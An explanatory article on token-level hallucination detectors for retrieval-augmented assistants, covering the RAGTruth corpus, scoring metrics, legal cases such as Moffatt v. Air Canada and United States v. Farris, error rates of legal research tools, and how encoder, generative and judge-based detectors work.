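# Token-level hallucination detection for monitoring retrieval-augmented assistants

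## What does a token-level hallucination detector decide?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method in which a large language model answers a question using documents fetched for that question. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* explains that developers use it when an answer depends on private data or on events later than the model's training data. A RAG assistant works in three steps. First, a search component searches a collection, such as a company's manuals or a set of news reports, for passages that seem relevant to the question. Software then adds those passages to the model's prompt alongside the question, often with an instruction to use nothing else. Finally, the model writes its answer one token at a time. A token is a word or word fragment that the model reads and writes as one unit.

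Nothing in the last step forces the model to keep to the passages. *Beyond Document Grounding* (2026), a paper on checking answers about code and documents, notes that the answer can contradict the passages, add information they lack, or cite a reference that appears nowhere in them. Researchers call such text a hallucination. The word is sometimes used more loosely, but here it means text that the supplied documents contradict or do not support. Text that they do support is called grounded. A token-level hallucination detector is a separate program that takes the question, the documents and the finished answer, and marks the tokens in the answer that lack support.

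### From scores to spans

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a large collection of model answers in which human annotators marked the unsupported text. In one example, the question is how to prepare for an ultrasound. One of the source passages gives weeks 20 to 32 as the best time for a 3D scan, and weeks 24 to 30 as the time of the best pictures. The answer advises booking a 3D scan "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures", and the annotators marked those eleven words as unsupported.

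Both numbers appear in the passage, as does every other word of the marked phrase except "pregnancy", at least in the excerpt that Niu and colleagues print. A check that looks up each word or number in the source would therefore pass the claim. The error is that the answer gives the wider range of weeks for the best pictures, while the passage gives the narrower one. To catch this, a detector has to compare the claims in the two texts, not just the words they share.

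*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the task. The detector gives each token tᵢ in an answer t₁, t₂, …, tₙ a score sᵢ between 0 and 1, where a higher score means that the token is more likely to be a hallucination. The operator picks a threshold β. The detector flags every token with sᵢ > β and joins neighbouring flagged tokens into a span, which software can highlight or cut. The paper's own tests are on mathematics, without fetched documents, but the definition also applies to retrieval-augmented assistants. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) describes a detector of this kind for RAG. A fairly small model reads the documents, question and answer as one sequence and outputs a probability for each token of the answer, and runs of tokens above 0.5 become spans.

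Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scores in the ultrasound answer stay near 0.1 up to the word "appointment", rise to 0.7 for "between 20 and 32 weeks", fall to 0.4 for "of pregnancy" and rise to 0.8 for "for the best pictures". At a threshold of 0.5, the detector returns two spans with a gap between them. At 0.3, it returns one span, the same as the annotators'. At 0.75, it returns only "for the best pictures", so the weeks are not highlighted. Much of what a user sees therefore depends on the chosen threshold, even though the scores are the same each time.

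Joining neighbouring tokens is reasonable because unsupported tokens come in runs. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) reports that, in the RAGTruth answers with whole words as tokens, a word has a 0.6% chance of being unsupported after a supported word and a 90.2% chance after an unsupported one. The median unsupported span is five words long.

A span's boundaries are partly a matter of convention. Changing either "best" to "good" or "20 and 32" to "24 and 30" would correct the ultrasound sentence, but the annotators marked the full phrase. The choice of boundaries affects a detector's score. Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SOPO*, define the output as a set of start and end positions in the text, empty if the whole answer is grounded, and like Niu and colleagues they score it by character overlap. The marked phrase is 58 characters long,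 so a detector that highlighted only "20 and 32" would have shown a reader where to look but found 9 of the 58 characters, or 16%.

### Coarser verdicts

Many tools classify units larger than a token. An answer-level detector (also called response-level, example-level or case-level) returns one verdict on whether the answer contains any unsupported content. For the ultrasound answer, the correct verdict is yes, which flags the whole answer, including its sound advice to wait until week 17 to learn the baby's sex.

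Sentence-level tools are finer than answer-level detectors but coarser than token-level ones. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service that treats each sentence as one claim and requires the sources to support all of it. Given sources on the film *Titanic*, the sentence "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet" gets no citation, although Winslet did star in it. The service also returns a support score for the whole answer, which is roughly the share of its claims that are grounded. An answer that combines this sentence with a supported one about the director scores 0.54. Neither the citations nor the score identifies "Brad Pitt" as the unsupported part, which a token-level detector is meant to do.

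Microsoft's service can run in a fast mode that returns only a yes or no, or in a slower mode that explains the ungrounded segments. A sample output in Microsoft's *Quickstart* includes a yes-or-no field, the proportion of the text that is ungrounded, and the ungrounded string, "12/hour."

Token-level verdicts are useful because the unsupported content in long RAG answers often sits in local spans, as Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026) observe in *CORTEX*. In RAGTruth, 43.1% of the answers contain at least one marked span, but by Itkin's count only 5.6% of the words are unsupported, so rejecting every answer with a marked span would discard a lot of good text. *Beyond Document Grounding* concludes that a checker should point to the unsupported string and not merely reject the answer. That is persuasive when someone will read or repair the text. When the system can only send or withhold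 an answer, an answer-level verdict is enough and is easier to get right. Token scores can also be used this way, by rejecting any answer with a flagged token, but an answer-level verdict can't be used to locate an error.

### Supported does not mean true

A flag means only that the supplied documents do not support the flagged words. In one of Microsoft's examples, a user asks for the current interest rate and the assistant answers 5%, but the source, dated July 2024, gives 4.5%. The service flags the 5% and offers 4.5% as a correction. If the rate had risen to 5% since then, the answer would be true and the flag would still be correct by the definition, but the correction would replace a current figure with an outdated one. Conversely, an answer that faithfully copies a mistake from a document is grounded, so even a perfect detector would leave it unmarked. Microsoft therefore advises customers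 to keep their sources accurate and up to date, particularly in fields such as healthcare.

Niu and colleagues faced the same distinction when they wrote their labelling rules. Models often add details that the source lacks but that may well be right, such as the name of a local officer or a remark that a restaurant takes credit cards. The annotators marked these as unsupported because, the paper says, models get detailed facts wrong fairly often, partly because their stored knowledge goes out of date, and RAG applications usually forbid facts without a source. They also gave such spans an extra label, "implicit_true", so that others can apply a looser rule. The label applies to 1,928 of the 14,289 marked spans (13.5%), and to about 29% of those in question answering. These spans may be correct statements even though the corpus counts them as hallucinations.

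A second extra label, "due_to_null", covers claims based on blanks in structured data. When a restaurant's record has no value for outdoor seating, for example, some models write that the restaurant has none. Niu and colleagues count that as unsupported because a blank means unknown. The label applies to 209 of the 354 spans marked in GPT-4's restaurant descriptions, so reading a blank as "no" would remove 59% of that model's marked errors on the task.

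An answer can also be supported by its sources without being useful. The ultrasound question was about how to prepare, but the two pieces of advice that Niu and colleagues print are both about when to go. A detector doesn't mark missing advice, because it scores only the words in the answer.

### The RAGTruth corpus

Much of the published work on these detectors trains or tests on RAGTruth, so its make-up matters. Niu and colleagues took 2,965 inputs of three kinds:

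- 989 everyday questions from MS MARCO, a set of search queries, each with three retrieved passages;
- 1,033 records of restaurants and nightlife businesses from Yelp, with up to three customer reviews each, from which the model had to write a description;
- 943 news articles to summarise.

They gave every input to six models from 2023, which were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Mistral AI's Mistral-7B, and three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, and collected 17,790 answers. The errors arose naturally, whereas several earlier collections provoked errors on purpose. In the prompt for questions, they told the models to answer strictly from the passages and gave them a sentence for declining when the passages were not enough. For business descriptions, they told the models not to make up information. For news, they asked only for a summary of a certain length.

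The annotators held degrees in English, communications or a related field. Two of them marked each answer independently, and answers whose marks differed considerably received a third review. The annotators agreed more often about whole answers than about exact spans. Each marked span was assigned one of four types.

*Evident conflict* is a plain contradiction that is easy to verify, such as a description of a restaurant as taking reservations when its record contains "RestaurantsReservations": false. The ultrasound error is also an evident conflict. *Subtle conflict* changes the meaning by replacing a term, as when a law against "disparaging" trademarks becomes a law against "disqualified" ones. *Evident baseless information* is an addition with no support in the source, such as a description that mentions takeout and delivery when the record lists only takeout. *Subtle baseless information*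 goes beyond the source by inference or assumption, as when a recipe calls for stirring in onions and the answer calls for stirring in "cooked onions".

The line between evident and subtle hallucinations is blurry. Niu and colleagues label as "subtle" a description that turns a reviewer's praise of a happy hour into a happy hour "daily from 4 pm to 7 pm", which many readers would call an obvious invention. Detectors often ignore this distinction. Kovács and Recski, for example, trained theirs only to separate supported from unsupported text. Baseless additions were far more common than conflicts, especially in question answering, so a check that looks only for contradictions would miss many hallucinations.

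Of the answers, 7,664 (43.1%) had at least one marked span. The share was 29.1% for question answering and 68.6% for the business descriptions. Across models, it ranged from about 14% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to about 66% for Mistral-7B. Longer answers tended to contain more marked spans, and in question answering and news summaries the spans clustered towards the end. The overall figure reflects one mix of tasks and 2023 models, so it should not be used to estimate how often an assistant errs in 2026. Niu and colleagues set aside 450 inputs and their 2,700 answers for testing.

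### How to score a detector

Each row of this table shows what a hypothetical detector flags at one threshold among 1,000 answer tokens. Of these tokens, 56 are unsupported, so the prevalence (the share of items that are unsupported) is 5.6%, the same as in Itkin's count.

| Threshold | Unsupported tokens flagged (of 56) | Supported tokens flagged (of 944) | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-positive rate |
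|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 14 | 14 | 50% | 25% | 33% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 28 | 84 | 25% | 50% | 33% | 8.9% |
| 0.1 | 42 | 238 | 15% | 75% | 25% | 25.2% |
| none (flag everything) | 56 | 944 | 5.6% | 100% | 11% | 100% |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsupported. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags 28 unsupported tokens and 84 supported ones, so its precision is 28/112, or 25%. Recall is the share of unsupported items that the detector flags, here 28/56, or 50%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), which is closer to the lower of the two. The false-positive rate is the share of supported items that the detector flags, here 84/944, or 8.9%. Accuracy, the share of all tokens classified correctly, is of little use when so few tokens are unsupported, because a detector that never flags anything reaches 94.4%.

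At a false-positive rate of 8.9%, three in four flags are wrong. Supported tokens outnumber unsupported ones by about 17 to 1, so flagging even a small share of them produces more false flags than correct ones. Precision therefore depends on the prevalence of unsupported tokens, and a precision measured on one set of answers does not transfer to a set with fewer errors.

Two other measures cover all thresholds at once. AUROC is the probability that a random unsupported item scores higher than a random supported one. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table's AUROC is 0.79, counting ties as half. Average precision (AP) is precision averaged over all recall levels. Each row of the table adds a quarter of the unsupported tokens, so AP here is the mean of 50%, 25%, 15% and 5.6%, or 0.24. For random scores, AP roughly equals the prevalence, which is 0.056 here.

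The same detector can thus look good on AUROC and poor on the other measures. Itkin's detector is a real example, with an AUROC of 0.840, an AP of 0.282 and a token-level F1 of 0.257. AP also shows that word matching achieves little and that the ultrasound answer is not unusual. When Itkin scored words only by whether they occur in the source, the AUROC was 0.597 and the AP was 0.054, an AP no better than random scores would get.

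Papers compute precision, recall and F1 over tokens, characters or whole answers, and results computed over different units are not comparable. On the same test answers, the larger detector of Kovács and Recski has an F1 of 79% by answer and 59% by character. Fully grounded answers need a different measure because they contain no hallucinations to find, which leaves recall undefined. Min and colleagues score these answers by the share of tokens that the detector leaves unflagged, which is one minus the false-positive rate.

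Finally, a detector is calibrated when the probabilities it assigns match the observed frequencies. If the scores in the table were calibrated, between 50% and 90% of the tokens scored between 0.5 and 0.9 would be unsupported. Only 14 of those 84 tokens are unsupported, or one in six. An operator who read a score of 0.7 from this detector as a 70% chance of error would greatly overestimate the risk, even though the detector ranks tokens fairly well.

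## Which harms from unsupported answers could a detector catch, and which lie beyond it?

A token-level detector checks an answer against documents, so it can prevent harm only when the answer conflicts with them and someone would otherwise have acted on it. Legal decisions are useful evidence because they record what the text contained, who relied on it and what harm followed. One such decision concerns an airline's chatbot, and another concerns a lawyer's drafting tool.

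### A refund and a criminal appeal

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and the same day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers who "have already travelled" could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought flights to Toronto and back at full price and then applied. The airline refused because its bereavement policy excluded claims made after travel. The chatbot's reply had included a link to the web page that set out this policy. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages (Rivers, 2024).

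The evidence suggests that Air Canada's chatbot did not use generative AI, although some news reports presented the case as a failure of generative AI. An airline spokesperson said the chatbot was built before generative AI became available, according to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*. The law firm McMillan suggests in *A Word of Caution* that the chatbot may have sent pre-written replies triggered by keywords, in which case the fault could have been an outdated script. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. Nothing shows that it retrieved documents, so the case is not evidence of how often retrieval-augmented assistants fail.

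The Moffatt case illustrates how much depends on the document a detector receives. If a RAG assistant had given Moffatt the same answer with the bereavement page as its source, the words about having already travelled would have contradicted the page, and a good detector would have flagged them. If the source had instead been an old script containing the 90-day rule, the answer would have been grounded. Even a perfect detector would have left it unmarked, and Moffatt would have lost the same amount of money.

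Air Canada argued that the correct rule was available elsewhere on its site, but Rivers found that customers relying on one part of a company's website had no reason to check it against another. Rivers also rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Such tribunal decisions set no precedent, as CTV News' *Air Canada chatbot decision a reminder of company liability* points out, but the reasoning would also apply to a RAG assistant.

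*United States v. Farris* (2026), decided by the Sixth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, is closer to the subject. Steven Howe, the court-appointed lawyer for John Farris, who was appealing a drug-trafficking sentence, had a staff member upload lower-court documents to CoCounsel, the AI platform of the legal database Westlaw, and produce first drafts of two briefs. Mondaq's *Click, Copy, Counsel?* recounts that Howe then worked on the drafts for several hours without properly checking the authorities they cited. The judges first became suspicious when they saw the main brief's file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results", according to the extract in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Tell Was the File Name of the Principal Brief* (2026).

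The briefs cited real cases, but some of the quotations were false and some of the legal arguments were misleading. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reprints the passage in which the court held that citing real authorities did not excuse Howe. The court denied him payment for the appeal and referred him to the chief judges of the federal courts concerned and to the Kentucky Bar Association. The affair also harmed Farris by delaying the appeal.

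A false quotation is about the easiest error for software to find, since a text search of the cited opinion will show that the words are missing. Detecting a misdescribed ruling requires comparing the meaning of the answer with that of the opinion, which is the task of a token-level detector. Both checks need the cited opinion. A detector that had only the uploaded court papers would find no support for any statement about an outside case, so its flags would not distinguish correct statements from incorrect ones.

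In February 2026, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) of the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, dealt with a similar problem in a brief containing quotations, citations and assertions that the underlying cases did not support.

### How often legal research tools err

Court decisions show that harm occurs, but not how often the tools fail. In the best-known measurement of failure rates, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three commercial tools that answer legal questions from retrieved documents: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, both from Thomson Reuters. At the time, LexisNexis was advertising "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

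The researchers assembled 202 questions, writing or adapting 162 and taking 40 word for word from existing sets. They registered the questions publicly before the tests so that they could not choose them based on which ones caused errors. Eighty were general research questions, some of them from bar-exam practice papers. Seventy depended on a particular place or date, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a mistaken premise. The team entered every question by hand between March and May 2024 and judged each answer against the law. Another person labelled 48 of the answers without seeing the first labels and agreed with those labels on 85.4% of the answers.

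Each answer received one of three verdicts. An accurate answer is correct and cites valid authority for its key claims. An incomplete answer either declines the question or makes correct claims without citing anything. A hallucinated answer is either incorrect or "misgrounded", which means that it cites a source that does not support the claim or does not apply. In one of the paper's examples, the statement that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is followed by a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. The statement is true and the case exists, but the case does not support the statement. This citation would still meet LexisNexis's advertised promise, which covers only whether the link leads to a real document.

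Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions, Ask Practical Law AI on slightly more than one in six, and Westlaw's tool on 33%. OpenAI's GPT-4, given the same questions without any retrieved documents, hallucinated on 43%, a figure repeated in LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Retrieval therefore helped, but much less than the companies had claimed. With only 202 questions, a rate of 17% has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way.

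These rates depend partly on how often a tool answers and how long its answers are. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions, partly because it searches only a library of in-house articles. Excluding incomplete answers, roughly half of its answers were hallucinated, against about a fifth for Lexis+ AI. A tool can thus keep its error rate per question low by answering few questions. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer has more chances to contain an error.

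The questions were deliberately hard, and Magesh and colleagues did not present the results as the error rate for everyday legal queries. The companies raised broader objections, and Thomson Reuters said its internal tests showed fewer hallucinations, according to LLRX. It had earlier refused the researchers access to Westlaw's tool three times. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version, has the same headline rates.

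These rates describe older versions of the tools. LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool soon after the tests, and the study included neither its Protégé nor the August 2025 version of CoCounsel. Newer models may well do better, but the companies have relied on internal data that they have not made public, as a legal blog quoted by LLRX complains. General leaderboards such as Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding and Vectara's hallucination leaderboard are not a substitute, because they leave out the search step, where many of the legal tools' errors began. Both give a model a document and score how closely it keeps to that document.

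### A safety problem or an ordinary defect?

The AI Incident Database (2026), a public catalogue of harms involving AI, logged the Farris case in July 2026 and lists the court, Farris and "judicial integrity" among the parties harmed. On this view, an unsupported passage in a brief is a safety failure of the same general kind as other harms from AI systems.

One reason to agree is that a fault in a widely used tool can affect the clients of many firms at once, whereas a careless lawyer harms that lawyer's own clients. By January 2024, at least 41 of the 100 largest US law firms had begun to use some form of AI, according to figures that Magesh and colleagues collected.

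Citations also make errors harder to notice. A reader who looks up an invented case won't find it, but to expose a misgrounded claim, they have to open the source, understand it, judge whether it is still good law and compare it with the answer. For this reason, Magesh and colleagues consider misgrounded claims potentially more dangerous than outright inventions. They add that lawyers must either check every proposition by hand, losing much of the time the tool saved, or skip the checks and neglect their duties.

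The harm can also be serious, and it may fall on someone who had no say in using the assistant, such as Farris, who did not choose CoCounsel. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has warned of "grave" consequences when chatbots give wrong answers to people whose financial lives are at risk, CTV News reports.

However, neither decision relied on the idea of AI safety. Rivers applied the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation, and the Sixth Circuit applied a lawyer's existing duty to check what he files. Moffatt lost about 650 dollars. If the error that caused this loss counts as a safety failure, then so do an invented happy hour in a restaurant description and nearly half the answers in RAGTruth. A label that covers all of these can't help an engineer or a regulator decide what to fix first.

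The objection is right about the label, but the problem remains. How much an error matters depends on how serious its consequences are and whether a competent person will check the text before anyone acts on it. A wrong opening time is a quality problem, but the same kind of error in a criminal appeal, a drug dose or a benefits decision can do serious and lasting damage, so a detector used there is a safety control. A company could reasonably hold the same detector to a much higher standard in those cases than for opening times.

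Official requirements also depend on the use. American lawyers must already follow professional rules, which most states have adopted from the American Bar Association's model. Rule 1.1 requires competence, and Rule 5.3 requires lawyers to supervise non-lawyers' work. The court in *Farris* cited Rule 5.3 when it faulted Howe for leaving staff to supervise the AI's output. These duties apply to the lawyer, not the maker of the tool.

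In July 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, a voluntary guide for developers and companies that deploy AI. It calls hallucination "confabulation", meaning false content that a system states with confidence. Its suggested actions include verifying the sources and citations in a system's output, both before release and during later monitoring.

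The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its accuracy duties cover only systems it classes as high-risk. Providers of those systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, state it in the instructions for use, and collect and analyse performance data once the product is on the market. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but lawmakers have since postponed them. The high-risk list includes tools that help a court research and interpret the law, but not an airline's customer-service chatbot or a private lawyer's research tool, so systems like those in the two cases above would generally fall outside these duties. Neither the profile nor the Act sets a maximum rate of unsupported content.

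### Errors that a detector could see

The legal study also gives a rough idea of how many errors a grounding check could catch. Magesh and colleagues compared the hallucinated answers with the lists of documents each tool had retrieved, and assigned likely causes. The table shows the share of each tool's hallucinated answers that each cause contributed to. The columns total more than 100% because an answer can have several causes.

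| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not legally apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Model misread or misreasoned from its sources | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

A token-level detector should do best on the errors in the third row, where the model had useful text and misstated it. Westlaw's tool hallucinated on 33% of questions, and this error occurred in 61% of those cases, or about 20% of all questions. The same calculation gives about 5% for Lexis+ AI. On this evidence, a detector would have had about four times as many of these errors to find in Westlaw's tool as in Lexis+ AI, although both are legal research tools and were tested on the same questions.

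These shares are only a rough guide, because an error with another cause can also leave a visible mismatch between the answer and its source. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule about mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it relied on a source that defines "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term. The error came from a failed search, but a careful detector could still flag it because the source did not support a claim about the doctrine.

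Some of the misreadings directly contradict the cited source. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the claim that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has got back part of the loan money. The Court had held the opposite. A detector given the relevant passage of the opinion should flag the claim.

Others depend on who said what. Another Westlaw answer credited a court with recognising players' full intellectual property rights in what they created in the online game *Second Life*. The passage it cited contains almost those words, but describes an announcement by the game's maker, Linden Research, the defendant. As with the ultrasound answer in RAGTruth, a check for matching words would pass the claim, so the detector has to detect that the speaker has changed.

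A third example began with a trick question about the notable opinions of Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who does not exist. Lexis+ AI offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case decided by a different judge. The researchers suspect that the search matched "Luther" to the plaintiff's name. A detector comparing the answer with the opinion should flag the words that name Wilgarten as the opinion's author, even though the citation is genuine.

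All this assumes that the detector receives the same passages as the model. The researchers could see which documents each tool had retrieved, but not which excerpts the model had received. The vendor is therefore much better placed than a customer to run a detector on such a product.

### Errors that even a perfect detector would pass

Even a perfect detector would miss a large class of harmful answers, because it doesn't check whether its documents are true or applicable. Earlier studies of retrieval-augmented systems often assumed that every document in the collection is both, but Magesh and colleagues point out that this assumption fails in law.

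**Outdated documents.** When the researchers tried out Lexis+ AI before the main study, it answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The tool cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a case that describes the *Casey* standard and that no court had overturned. The answer relied on that description, so a detector that compared the two texts would find support for it. To catch the error, a system needs to know about the later decision. Lawyers check for such decisions with citators, databases that record how later courts have treated each case, but here the citator misleadingly gave *Reynolds* a positive symbol.

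**Omitted conditions.** When asked about another matter, Lexis+ AI answered that a new Missouri law makes unauthorised camping on state-owned land a misdemeanour, and cited *Byrd v. State*. The opinion describes the law in those terms but then strikes it down, which the answer left out. If the detector's excerpt ends before the ruling, every word of the answer is supported. Given the whole opinion, a strict detector might flag "makes" as contradicted, but it can't flag the omission itself because the answer has no token for the missing ruling.

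**Insufficient retrieval.** One bar-exam question asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a death in a plane crash. Answering it requires recognising that the real issue is negligence, but Ask Practical Law AI searched for motions to dismiss and retrieved material on bankruptcy and patent cases. A model could summarise that material faithfully, and its answer would be fully grounded but no help with the question. Checking that an answer follows the documents doesn't establish that they are sufficient to answer the question, so a system has to check this separately, preferably before the model writes anything.

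**Wrong or missing citations.** A detector usually compares an answer with all the retrieved documents together, so it can miss a wrong citation. Suppose an answer cites *Miranda* for a statement about same-sex marriage, which was decided in *Obergefell v. Hodges*. If both decisions were retrieved, the detector would find support for the statement in *Obergefell* and pass it. Catching a misgrounded citation requires comparing each claim with the source it cites.

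Even that comparison fails when the model draws on a source without citing it. In many answers, Westlaw's tool stated a rule from an overruled case and gave no citation for it. In one, the rule came from a Missouri decision that the state's supreme court had overruled on that point, and the decision appeared only in the search results below the answer. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added citations after writing the text and left out any case with a red warning flag in Westlaw's citator. If so, the design hid the source of the claims most likely to be false. A detector with access to the old decision would count the rule as grounded, while one limited to cited sources would flag it as unsupported, along with every true statement that lacked a citation.

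**True additions.** A detector can correctly flag a statement as unsupported even though it is true, as with the interest rate in Microsoft's example. When asked whether the law in the Fifth Circuit can bar a person under a domestic-violence restraining order from buying a gun, Ask Practical Law AI answered yes. The article it cited reported that the Fifth Circuit had struck down the federal ban on such people possessing guns, so the researchers counted the answer as a hallucination. In June 2024, weeks after the test, the Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit and upheld the ban. The answer is now true, but a detector checking it against the same article would still flag it.

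## How do detectors score each token?

Some token-level detectors are classifiers that read all the text and output a score for each token. Others are language models trained or prompted to write out the unsupported passages. Still others measure what happens inside a language model while it processes the answer. The method determines what training data an operator needs, which models the operator must have access to, and which errors the detector is likely to miss.

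### Encoders that classify every token

LettuceDetect, by Kovács and Recski, is a simple detector built on ModernBERT, an encoder. An encoder is a language model that processes text but doesn't generate it. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents the token in the context of the words on both sides. The models behind chatbots process text from left to right, so their vector for a token reflects only that token and the ones before it.

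The difference matters for the ultrasound answer in RAGTruth. "Between 20 and 32 weeks" is a correct time for a 3D scan, but it becomes wrong when the sentence continues with "for the best pictures". An encoder can use those last words when it scores "20", but a left-to-right model processes "20" before them.

To train LettuceDetect, Kovács and Recski joined the documents, question and answer of each RAGTruth example into one sequence, in that order, with markers between the parts. On top of ModernBERT they added a layer that converts each token's vector into a probability pᵢ that the token is unsupported. The human annotations supply the target yᵢ, which is 1 inside a marked span and 0 elsewhere. Training adjusts the model to reduce the cross-entropy loss

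L = −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)],

where the sum covers only the n tokens of the answer. An unsupported token with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30 to the sum, while a supported token with the same probability adds only 0.11.

Document and question tokens carry a dummy label that excludes them from the loss. Asking whether a document is supported makes no sense here, and documents are usually much longer than answers, so including their tokens would let them dominate the loss. The document and question tokens still affect the result because the vector of every answer token draws on them.

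Kovács and Recski trained their detector for six epochs and kept the version with the best token-level F1. The detector forms its spans at a threshold of 0.5, which is not necessarily the best value. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) tuned the threshold for a similar ModernBERT detector on a separate development set and found that 0.68 gave the highest F1.

LettuceDetect has no built-in rules about numbers or dates. In one RAGTruth example, the passage states that the third quartile splits off the lowest 75% of the data, or the highest 25%, but the answer has "the highest 75%". If LettuceDetect flags that phrase, it does so because it learned to recognize recombined facts from training on thousands of marked answers. Its performance therefore depends heavily on those examples.

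Encoders were long limited by how much text they could accept. BERT, ModernBERT's ancestor, accepts at most 512 tokens, but Kovács and Recski found that RAGTruth examples average 801 tokens and run to 2,632. ModernBERT accepts 8,192 tokens, and LettuceDetect uses up to 4,096 of them. An earlier detector, *Luna* (2024), used a different long-context encoder already trained on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. LettuceDetect skips that step and trains only on RAGTruth.

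### Language models that write out the errors

A detector can also be an ordinary generative model trained to identify the unsupported parts of an answer. For RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B for this task, meaning they trained the existing model further on their annotated examples. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* instructs a similar Llama detector to return a "hallucination list" in JSON, a structured text format, or an empty list if the answer contains no hallucination.

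*Beyond Document Grounding* introduces LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B, a 2026 detector that works the same way but uses a newer, smaller model. Its prompt defines the context as the only trusted evidence and instructs the model to quote each unsupported string word for word. The model also labels each string as a contradiction, an unsupported addition or a fabricated reference. Software then searches the answer for the quoted strings and marks the matching characters.

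This last step can fail. If the model quotes "2019" and the answer contains "2019" twice, the quote doesn't identify which occurrence is wrong. If the model paraphrases instead of quoting, the search finds nothing. Min and colleagues asked four general models to quote the wrong fragments of mathematical answers. GPT-4.1 reproduced the text exactly for 96% of fragments, but a small DeepSeek model did so for only 27%. It often changed formulas or paragraph breaks. A model fine-tuned on exact quotations should do better, but it could still misquote.

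The output also lacks graded scores. A token is either on the list or not, so an operator who wants to catch more errors has no threshold to lower. Min and colleagues point out that when such a model misses an error completely, every token in the answer gets a score of zero. Running the model several times and counting how often it quotes each token would produce graded scores, but would take several times as much compute.

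However, a generative detector reads the whole answer before it writes anything, so it can use the words "for the best pictures" when judging "20 and 32". It can also name the type of error. LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B can accept 32,768 tokens, eight times as many as the original LettuceDetect.

Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the annotated list token by token, which is not quite the goal. A quotation that starts one word too early is a different string from the annotated one, but it would highlight nearly the same passage for a reader. Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch by letting the model write a complete list and then rewarding it according to how good the list is. RL4HS, a detector that Su and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes as its reward the F1 between predicted and annotated spans, as *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) recounts. Dong and colleagues write out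 a reward of this kind for their own detector, SOPO. If Ŝ is the set of predicted spans and S* the set of annotated ones, then

r = 1 if Ŝ and S* are both empty, and r = F1(Ŝ, S*) otherwise.

In the ultrasound answer, a detector that quoted only "20 and 32" would earn 0.27, because it would cover 9 of the 58 marked characters and no unmarked ones. One that quoted the whole marked phrase plus 58 characters of correct text would earn 0.67. Both rewards are sensible, but the rule for grounded answers is harsher. An empty list earns 1, and even one short quotation reduces the reward to 0.

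That favors quoting nothing when it is unclear whether an answer contains an error. Suppose the detector's spans earn 0.6 on average when an answer contains an error. If the chance of an error is q, quoting something earns 0.6q on average and quoting nothing earns 1 − q, so quoting earns more only when q exceeds 1/1.6, or about 63%. Unless the training procedure corrects for this, a detector trained on such a reward will tend to pass doubtful answers, which an operator of a medical assistant might want flagged.

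SOPO revises its list of spans over several turns and averages the reward across those turns. A detector that receives 0.4 and then 0.8 gets 0.6, so finding the right spans early gives a higher average reward than finding them late.

### General models as judges

An operator without labelled data can give the same kind of prompt to a large general-purpose model, which researchers call a judge. *Beyond Document Grounding* did this with two models, of 120 billion and 550 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), using the prompt written for its own 2-billion-parameter detector. The judge works the same way as the detector, but it has not learned from labelled examples where annotators start and end a span or what they leave unmarked.

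A judge may also use knowledge from outside the documents. For example, it may mark a correct interest rate as supported even though the documents don't contain it. Prompts are meant to prevent this by restricting the judge to the documents. On code, the judges in *Beyond Document Grounding* often made the opposite error, flagging correct new lines merely because they were new.

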